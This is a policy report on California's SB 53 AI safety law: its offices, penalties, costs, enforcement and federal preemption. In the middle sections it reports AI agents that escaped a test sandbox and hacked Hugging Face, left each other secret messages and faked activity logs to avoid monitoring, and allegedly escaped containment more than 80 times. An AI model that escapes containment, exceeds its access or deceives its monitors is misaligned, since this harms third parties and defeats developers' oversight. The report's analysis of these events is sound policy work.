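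Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of that. The committee's September analysis called these penalties much more lenient than those in SB 1047, whose maximums rose with the cost of training.

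SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047 about when penalties apply. SB 1047 allowed most penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek them from a company that merely fails to publish its framework. The weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes the framework it has to follow. A precise promise creates a risk of penalties, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less.

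Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty section covers only large ones. If a company with $200 million in revenue hid an incident, the Attorney General would need another law to sue it under. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but SB 53, unlike the final SB 1047, doesn't expressly give the Attorney General the right to request them.

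### What GovOps hosts

GovOps must host a 14-member consortium that designs CalCompute. The secretary of GovOps appoints eight members: four from universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

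The consortium's members are unpaid and have no authority over developers. They must estimate what CalCompute would cost, suggest who should run it, decide how to choose its users, and try to place it within the University of California. GovOps has to send their report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. As in SB 1047, this section takes effect only if lawmakers appropriate money for it.

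### What moved, weakened or disappeared

The table compares SB 53 with the July 2024 text of SB 1047 and with the final text.

| Function | July 2024, with the Division | Final SB 1047, with the Board | SB 53 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the compute threshold | Division, by regulation | GovOps, by regulation that the Board approves | CDT recommends and the Legislature decides | Weaker |
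| Issue safety guidance | Division | GovOps, with the Board's approval | No office | Gone |
| Set rules for auditors | Division, by guidance | GovOps, by binding regulation that the Board approves | No office, and no mandatory audits | Gone |
| Receive incident reports | Division, within 72 hours | Attorney General, within 72 hours | Cal OES, within 15 days | Moved and weaker |
| Report on incidents | Division publishes anonymized reports | No office | Cal OES sends a yearly summary to the Legislature and Governor | Restored in part |
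| Review compliance filings | Division reviews certifications and publishes a summary | Attorney General receives statements but need not review them | No regular compliance statements | Gone |
| See full safety plans | Division receives them | Attorney General can request them | No express right | Weaker |
| Receive summaries of internal-use risks | No separate filing | No separate filing | Cal OES | New |
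| Advise on AI emergencies | Division | No office | No office | Gone |
| Obtain cloud companies' customer records | Division and Attorney General | Attorney General | No office | Gone |
| Accept federal rules as a substitute | No office | No office | Cal OES, for incident reporting | New |
| Sue developers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, for up to $1 million per violation | Lower maximum |
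| Plan CalCompute | CDT | Consortium in GovOps | Consortium in GovOps | Little change |

The largest loss is the power to make binding rules about which models the law covers and how auditors work. The only regulations under SB 53 let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's. The state doesn't tell developers whether their testing is good enough, and it has no duty to offer even nonbinding advice.

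SB 53 drops the required audits and the rules for them. A large frontier developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the text allows it to say that it uses few or none. This leaves journalists, researchers and employees to notice when a company does not follow its published framework.

Cal OES receives the incident reports under SB 53, so it seems well suited to give the emergency advice once planned for the Division, but oddly, the law does not assign it this job.

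### How the bill shrank during 2025

SB 53 dealt mainly with CalCompute and whistleblowers when the Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, 2025. Senator Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, after the Governor's working group released its report. Under that version, the Attorney General would have received the incident reports.

The July text also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented this as the bill's alternative to the Board. The Attorney General could have added criteria such as a model's abilities, but the definition could have covered only well-resourced companies at the frontier of AI development. If smaller companies had proved dangerous, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

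This arrangement had fewer internal checks than the one that led the committee to propose a board in 2024, but the committee did not propose one this time. A single elected official, the Attorney General, would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue. The limits on this power made it less alarming, and voters could have removed an Attorney General who abused it.

The committee did want audits. It compared developers that assess themselves to students grading their own exams, and it persuaded Wiener to require a yearly independent audit from 2030. The requirement would have started that late because people had told the working group that the auditing industry was immature. An auditor would have checked whether a company had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. Auditors would have sent the Attorney General a short summary of each audit,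 and the Attorney General would have included the summaries in a yearly report.

Both provisions were gone by September 5. An Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), still listed the Attorney General's power to redefine developers but no longer mentioned audits. The revenue threshold had already risen from $100 million to $500 million. Amendments on September 5 replaced the Attorney General's power with CDT's recommendations and moved the incident reports to Cal OES.

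The same round of changes lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors, which left outside testers unprotected. The July text would also have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but they now send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. The public gets less information as a result, though companies may be more candid in a document their competitors cannot read.

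The amendments were extensive enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to committee for another hearing on September 11. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, testified that they resulted from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the CalMatters transcript. Wiener told the committee that the Attorney General would no longer issue regulations but did not explain why.

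The administration took part in the talks, and the changes moved work from the Attorney General, an elected official whom the Governor cannot dismiss, to two offices whose directors the Governor can dismiss. This does not prove that the Governor's staff asked for the move. Cal OES already housed the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's work on cyber threats, and the committee had asked in July whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond quickly to an emergency. These are good reasons for choosing Cal OES, but they do not explain why CDT received only an advisory role.

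### Who supported and opposed the final bill

SB 53 passed its final votes by wider margins than SB 1047 did, especially in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 59 to 7 there on September 12, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047 a year earlier. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 29 to 8.

Besides Encode, the sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project. Supporters included the University of California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and several AI safety groups. Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, after more hesitant letters about SB 1047. In the letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the company contrasted the new disclosure duties with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." It warned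 that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

The committee listed none of the other leading developers as supporters or opponents. When its vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. These three argued in a joint letter that a small company could build a dangerous model, so the law should not depend on a developer's revenue. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The three groups overlooked the lighter duties SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers, but those companies do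 not have to write a framework and face none of the law's civil penalties.

The three groups also worried that hackers or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries from Cal OES. The law requires Cal OES to protect the reports but does not specify how. The groups wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and called $1 million excessive for a paperwork error. However, $1 million is the maximum, and the penalty must depend on the violation's severity.

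The Chamber of Progress objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs as arbitrary. SB 1047 had such a threshold, but SB 53 did not. The group may have confused it with the $100 million revenue threshold in the July version.

### Did using existing offices save money?

The estimates changed when the tasks moved to different bodies. In August, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) gave estimates for a version that assigned most of the work to the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the September 5 text, gave new estimates.

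| Office | Estimate before the September amendments | Estimate after them |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | At least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, if it hired staff for enforcement |
| Cal OES | No task | Possibly the low millions of dollars a year, plus setup costs |
| CDT | No task | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
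| GovOps, to plan CalCompute | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |

The Department of Justice based its August figure on eight positions, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, and on outside consultants. It said it could not do the work without new funding. The later estimates for Cal OES and CDT are much rougher and depend on how many people each office hires. Neither set of estimates includes the cost of running CalCompute, and the Labor Commissioner's possible costs from whistleblower cases are unknown.

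Moving the work probably did not save money. If Cal OES spends $2 million a year, CDT $300,000 and the Department of Justice $200,000, the total is $2.5 million. In August, the Department of Justice alone expected to spend $500,000 less than that each year, even though the state then still had to write regulations and handle audit summaries, duties that were gone by September. Cal OES's new duty to handle confidential risk summaries may account for part of the increase, but it also had to build a new reporting system and find people who understood the reports.

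Senators may not have known about the new costs when they cast their final votes. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) described the September 5 text but repeated the August estimate for the Department of Justice and listed no costs for Cal OES or CDT. It also included an old statement from Wiener that the Attorney General could adjust the law's scope.

SB 53 looks cheaper than SB 1047, but the 2024 estimate for SB 1047 covered much more work. GovOps expected the Division and the Board to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, not counting the Attorney General's lawsuits or CalCompute. In the example above, Cal OES and CDT together cost $2.3 million, less than half of GovOps's lowest figure.

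Using an existing office saves some money because it already has a director, lawyers and a payroll department, and the state does not have to support nine board members. But the main expense in both years was specialist staff, and an engineer who can assess an AI incident costs about as much at Cal OES as at a new agency. The exact saving is unknown because no state office estimated what a dedicated body would spend on SB 53's tasks. Most of the difference in cost from SB 1047 is probably because SB 53 gives the state less work.

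Developers' fees would have funded the Division under the July 2024 text, but SB 53 charges no fees and contains no appropriation. Its costs fall almost entirely on the General Fund, so Cal OES, CDT and the Department of Justice must seek money for AI oversight in the same budget as the rest of their work.

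## How have the existing bodies carried out SB 53?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By early December, Cal OES had a portal for incident reports, CDT's first recommendations were due within weeks, and the Attorney General had sued OpenAI under the state's older Unfair Competition Law. The law's first big test came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company. A Cal OES official told lawmakers that the hack did not meet the threshold for a report.

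### What each office has set up

Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents through a secure portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of Cal OES's cyber threat unit. Large developers use the same portal to send confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models. The page lists no federal rule that developers may follow instead of California's.

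The public does not yet know how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. Cal OES's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, along with the Attorney General's report on whistleblowers and CDT's recommendations. The Cal OES report may not reveal much, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

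Newsom requested 11 positions for SB 53 in his budget for the fiscal year that began in July 2026. The figures for Cal OES and the Department of Justice come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), and those for CDT come from the same committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026).

| Office | Positions | Request for 2026–27 | Later years |
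|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year |
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 a year |
| CDT | 1 | $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, plus the cost of the position | The cost of the position |

These are requests, not final appropriations. Committee staff recommended approving CDT's request in April but had left the other two open in March.

In September 2025, lawmakers expected Cal OES, which reads developers' reports, to have the largest cost, estimated at possibly the low millions of dollars a year. Cal OES asked for much less than that, and most of the money requested would go to the Department of Justice, which sues developers. The department asked for eight positions, the same number as in August 2025, when the bill still directed incident reports to the Attorney General and gave that office the power to write regulations.

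Two positions is a small team for Cal OES, which has about 1,900. The same budget requested three positions to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. Cal OES would get two more people to write a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, under another 2025 law, and they might be able to help with incident reports.

CDT's single position is for an information technology manager, who would lead the yearly review of SB 53's definitions, consult companies and researchers, follow federal and international standards, and act as the main contact with GovOps, Cal OES and the Attorney General. CDT told lawmakers it could not meet its deadline without the money. But even a manager who started on the first day of the fiscal year would have had only six months to produce the first recommendations.

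GovOps's requests on the April agenda included an education program and a civil rights office, but no funding for CalCompute. Unless lawmakers fund CalCompute elsewhere in the budget, GovOps has no consortium to host.

### The hack that did not count

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for downloading software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems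 with stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack several days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents, copies of the models working semi-independently, took part.

At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. On the public facts, he was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the kinds involving stolen model weights and loss of control. The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, which rules out a third.

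The fourth kind, deception by a model, is harder to rule out. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED described when it reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log could be a way of deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring.

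The deception would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. But agents that can break into a company without instructions and conceal it have two of the abilities needed for a much worse attack. The law does not define "materially," so reasonable officials could disagree.

Snow gave his view before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published findings in late August that might have changed it. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one afterward.

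OpenAI let the two organizations examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. Cal OES could not have filled these gaps because it has no power to investigate a company.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his 2024 bill, would have covered the hack. This is plausible, because the bill counted some dangerous behavior that no user had requested as a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had helped promote the bill, argued that its mandatory audits could also have led to better precautions. But a yearly audit might not have examined the test environment in time, and under the bill's final version, incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General, but nobody would have had to publish them.

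### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

Cal OES defended the reporting rules, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is sensible, since minor reports could overwhelm an office with two people for this work. But similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law, as did one in May when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, so the state had to learn about all of them from companies or reporters.

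On August 21, OpenAI asked California to tighten the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It also wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would fit that description, but a model that reached the internet without attacking anyone might not.

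Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, objected that the changes OpenAI requested would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. He also accepted that more capable models might need such protections (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lawmakers could have answered the cost objection by applying the new duties only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but they had little time to do so because OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session.

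Newsom's office responded to criticism of SB 53 by telling Mission Local that lawmakers had designed it "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." This is only partly true of the incident rules. CDT's yearly review must cover which models and companies the law applies to, but not what counts as a critical safety incident. CDT's manager could still say in the yearly report that the definition is too narrow, and lawmakers can change it at any time, but no office has the job of alerting them to the problem.

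### Allegations that OpenAI broke the law

SB 53's first public test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking extra precautions, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

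The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with the release. Before SB 53, the accusation would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI, but now the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it was right. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to a second report by Fortune (2026).

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark suggests that the state had not publicly answered the complaint six months after it was made.

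The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the danger that it might lose control of a model, but the group said the company had not done so for its new Astra models. This case should be easier to judge than the first, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document, whereas checking whether its safeguards match its promises may require access to internal records.

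### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack, although Cal OES did not consider it reportable. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring the rest of the AI industry's compliance with California law.

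On November 16, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices. He also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

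In addition to the one hack, the suit alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to Katz (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Bonta also said that the company had not provided detailed information about dozens of other incidents. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could support a claim under it. But Bonta's main claims do not depend on whether the hack was a critical safety incident. He can argue that OpenAI acted unfairly or deceived the public even if it did not have to report the hack to Cal OES.

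Other states' attorneys general moved earlier without a law like SB 53. On August 3, Iowa led a group of 15 states that demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later, over a month before California's. These cases suggest that attorneys general's ordinary powers to investigate companies were more useful here than SB 53's reporting system. But those powers worked only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the hack public. A reporting system should help the state find incidents that companies would prefer to keep quiet.

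### Did OpenAI have to report the incident behind its September pause?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause itself neither created nor removed a duty to report. SB 53's reporting rule applies only to models above a compute threshold, so the first step is to establish whether the research model was above it.

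If it was above the threshold, the answer depends on what else happened.

| Kind of incident | Facts that would have made it reportable | Facts that would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Someone accessed, changed or copied the weights without permission, and a person died or was injured | A copy of the weights left OpenAI, but nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | The model helped cause harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A minor break-in at another company |
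| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the model, and a person died or was injured | The model used the internet without permission, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception by the model | The model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The model used an open connection without hiding it, or deceived OpenAI only in a test designed to provoke deception |

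Limited internet access alone would therefore not have required a report. Since there is no sign that anyone was hurt, deception is the only kind of reportable incident likely to be relevant. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to file a report if the model had disguised its internet traffic to evade OpenAI's monitors and then looked for ways to attack a power company. If an engineer had left a connection open by mistake and the model had downloaded a software manual, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it.

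If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on the day the pause began, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on October 5.

Cal OES might also have learned about the event from OpenAI's next regular filing, which had to summarize any assessment the company made of whether its internal use of the model could lead to a catastrophe. That filing would have been confidential and might not have described the incident. The lack of a public report is therefore no evidence that OpenAI didn't tell Cal OES about the event, or that it broke the law if it didn't.

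### Does dividing the work matter?

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted some of these problems in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the Hugging Face case, the state learned what happened from the companies and from outside investigators. Complaints about OpenAI's framework came from a watchdog group.

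The best reply is that SB 53 requires very little of the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the law sets no specific standards for developers' disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state doesn't need a team of engineers to check whether a developer has published a framework, and researchers and journalists can read the published ones for free.

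This reply works for the publication requirements but not for incident reports. Cal OES has to review every developer's report and may have to decide whether a model's deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe. That takes technical knowledge, as does judging whether a company kept a promise to use adequate safeguards. The offices have started to look for this expertise. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists."

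The competition for these people is visible in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 others on how to implement SB 53. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works for the state at Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, the critic of the Division, advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI. Three people are too few to prove a trend.

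The Carnegie report gives a more hopeful assessment of SB 53 than the law's critics do. It describes the law as a "trust but verify" system in which companies choose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It says California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the system has relied much more on trust than on verification, because Cal OES cannot inspect companies and no auditor is required to inspect them.

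More powers and a broader definition of an incident would have made a bigger difference than a single office alone. The same 11 people in one office would still have needed a subpoena to see OpenAI's records, and the Hugging Face hack would still have fallen outside most of the definition.

Dividing the work among three offices has also left none of them responsible for explaining whether the law as a whole is working. Cal OES decides how to handle a report, CDT studies who the law should cover, and the Attorney General decides whether to sue. The closest thing to a coordinator is CDT's manager, who has no authority over the other two offices. A dedicated body could have compared the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and recommended a new definition. The Legislature could also give that task to Cal OES without creating a new body.

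### Federal pressure on state AI laws

California has been building this system while the federal government tries to limit state AI laws. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, a state law on the same subject. In 2025, congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and then a similar provision in an annual defense bill. California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing the second proposal, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Neither proposal became law.

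President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard is a particular threat to SB 53, which consists largely of reporting and disclosure rules.

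An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress passes a statute overriding it, a federal agency with the legal authority to override it does so, or a court strikes it down.

Companies can also go to court. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Bonta over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that the law destroyed trade secrets and was unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A similar argument against SB 53 would be weaker because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

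Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by the fall of 2026, Trump had also proposed a self-regulatory safety framework for AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Cal OES could accept such a framework in place of California's reporting rules only if it was at least as demanding in substance, so a voluntary promise to be careful would not be enough.

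Legal uncertainty gives the state a reason not to spend heavily on specialists whose jobs depend on one law. It also takes up lawyers' time. The California Department of Justice expected to need $34 million in 2025–26 to fight federal actions on subjects such as immigration, health care and federal funding, about 15 times its first-year request for SB 53. Bonta's use of the Unfair Competition Law offers some protection against this uncertainty, because a federal ban on AI-specific laws might leave a general consumer law in place.

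There is no direct evidence that federal pressure made the SB 53 requests smaller, and Newsom asked for ongoing rather than temporary positions at all three offices. The pressure may increase, however. The Next Web reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects one in the first part of 2027. If Congress passes a law that replaces state rules, Cal OES could lose its reporting duties soon after it sends the Legislature its first report.

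## When has California created or considered other technology regulators?

California's strongest precedent for a dedicated technology regulator is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 through Proposition 24. In late 2025, Alexander Oldham filed a ballot measure to create a powerful AI Safety Commission, but withdrew it before the election. In 2026, lawmakers considered an AI standards commission, then dropped it and gave a smaller version of its work to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). They did create one new technology body that year, an advisory panel on children's online safety.

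### The California Privacy Protection Agency

Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency to implement and enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law that lets people see and delete the personal information businesses hold about them and stop its sale. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, led the campaign for the proposition and now sits on the agency's board, according to its *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026).

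The California Privacy Protection Agency's board has five members under section 1798.199.10 of the California Civil Code. The Governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. A governor therefore cannot control this board alone, but could have controlled either version of the Board of Frontier Models.

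In other ways the two boards were so similar that SB 1047's drafters probably borrowed from Proposition 24. The privacy agency's board members must also stay free of outside influence, may not take instructions from anyone and can serve up to eight consecutive years. Whoever appointed them can dismiss them at any time. Unlike SB 1047, Proposition 24 restricts where members can work after they leave.

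The agency's funding is much more secure than the Division's would have been. Section 1798.199.95 appropriates $10 million a year to the agency from the General Fund, adjusted for the cost of living. The agency therefore doesn't need lawmakers to approve its basic budget every year, whereas the Division would have.

The agency can also write binding regulations and fine companies. Its enforcement division investigates possible violations, and the board decides what to do about them (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions*). In November 2026, the agency announced that the car rental company Hertz would pay $1.55 million and change its privacy practices (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026)).

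The Attorney General can also sue companies under the same privacy law. Section 1798.199.90 keeps the two from punishing a company twice. It makes the agency pause its case if the Attorney General asks, and bars the Attorney General from suing over a violation the agency has already ruled on. SB 1047 did not need such a rule because neither the Division nor the Board could have penalized anyone.

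### How long the agency took to start

Even with guaranteed money, the agency started slowly. State officials named its first board in March 2021, four months after the vote, and the board hired an executive director that October. Proposition 24 set a July 1, 2022 deadline for the first regulations, but they took effect on March 29, 2023, almost 29 months after the vote. The agency announced its first fine under the main privacy law, against Honda, in March 2025.

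This record suggests SB 1047's schedule was optimistic. The final bill would have given GovOps 24 months from the law's effective date to write its first regulations and get the Board's approval. GovOps already existed, which would have saved some time, but it would have had no guaranteed funding and would have been writing rules for a newer industry.

The privacy agency is now well established. In January 2026, it opened a website where people can make one request for all registered data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) to delete their records. Smalley (2026) reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that more than 600,000 Californians use the site, and that the agency had led the push for two new privacy laws under its departing director, Tom Kemp. SB 53 gives no office a comparable role, and CDT's only task under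 that law is to review a few definitions.

### How the rules on automated decisions became narrower

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making, which made it California's first regulator with a broad mandate over some uses of AI. In November 2024, the board began formal work on a draft. It covered software used to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, even when a human made the decision and the software played a key part. The draft also covered some targeted advertising and the use of personal information to train AI. Mactaggart voted against moving ahead because he thought the draft went too far.

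Business groups and some legislators also objected, and in April 2025 Governor Newsom wrote to the agency to warn about costs and unintended consequences. The board cut the advertising and training provisions in May. The rules it adopted in July cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 job applicants, and a manager who understands the rankings reviews them, considers other information and makes the final choice. The original draft could have covered the software because it strongly influenced the decision, but the final rules do not if the manager's review is genuine. The final rules do apply if the employer automatically rejects the bottom 400.

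Proposition 24 protected the agency's existence and budget, but not its policies. Newsom could not have abolished the agency or vetoed the rules, and he appointed only two of the five board members, yet the board moved much closer to his position. The board may simply have agreed with some of the objections, since even Proposition 24's author shared them.

### The proposed AI Safety Commission

Oldham's initiative would have created a much more powerful AI regulator than the Division or the Board. As amended, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham 2026) would have applied to companies with large AI research operations in California. It addressed job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power, while SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophes.

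Each company would have had to publish a plan for preventing or compensating for these harms. The California AI Safety Commission would have reviewed the plans and given companies one-year certificates if they followed "Demonstrated Best Practices," meaning methods that at least one frontier company had already used successfully. Companies would also have had to notify the commission before a "capability expansion," such as training a much larger model or letting a system run for longer without human approval.

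Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate how the commission could have delayed an expansion. Alder has a certificate, so it gives 14 days' notice and goes ahead unless the commission finds an emergency. Birch has no certificate and must give 45 days' notice. The commission could delay Birch for up to 180 days, but only if it finds all of the following:

- Birch's plan is seriously inadequate for at least one kind of harm;
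- a certified company, such as Alder, has shown that better protection is feasible;
- the weakness creates a material risk;
- a delay is necessary to stop Birch from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

Birch could end the delay early by fixing the problem. If the commission missed its own deadline, Birch could proceed.

The comparison with competitors was meant to reward careful companies, but it would have prevented the commission from delaying anyone over a problem that no company had solved. The commission's ordinary power would therefore have been weakest when the whole industry was unprepared for a new danger. To act then, it would have needed an emergency order, which required substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe, an imminent loss of human control, or a company's active circumvention of required safety controls. The order would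 have expired after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended it for up to 60 days.

The commission could also have subpoenaed records and audited companies' California operations. After the Hugging Face hack, for example, it could have demanded OpenAI's internal logs, which Cal OES has no power to demand. If a company expanded a model in defiance of an order, the commission could have fined it up to 20 percent of its California revenue from the period of the violation.

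### The commission's independence and money

The Governor would have appointed three of the seven commissioners, the Attorney General two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker one each. They would have served staggered six-year terms and could have lost their seats only for reasons such as neglect or bias toward the companies they regulated. Oldham's text also barred people from becoming commissioners within three years of holding a senior job at a frontier company, and from working for such a company within five years of leaving the commission. These protections were much stronger than those for the Board of Frontier Models or the privacy agency's board.

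The text would also have let the commission pay more than standard state salaries so that it could hire experts. The companies would have funded this through a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue, capped at $20 million each. At the full rate, a company would have reached the cap at $4 billion in California revenue, so two companies of that size could have supplied $40 million a year.

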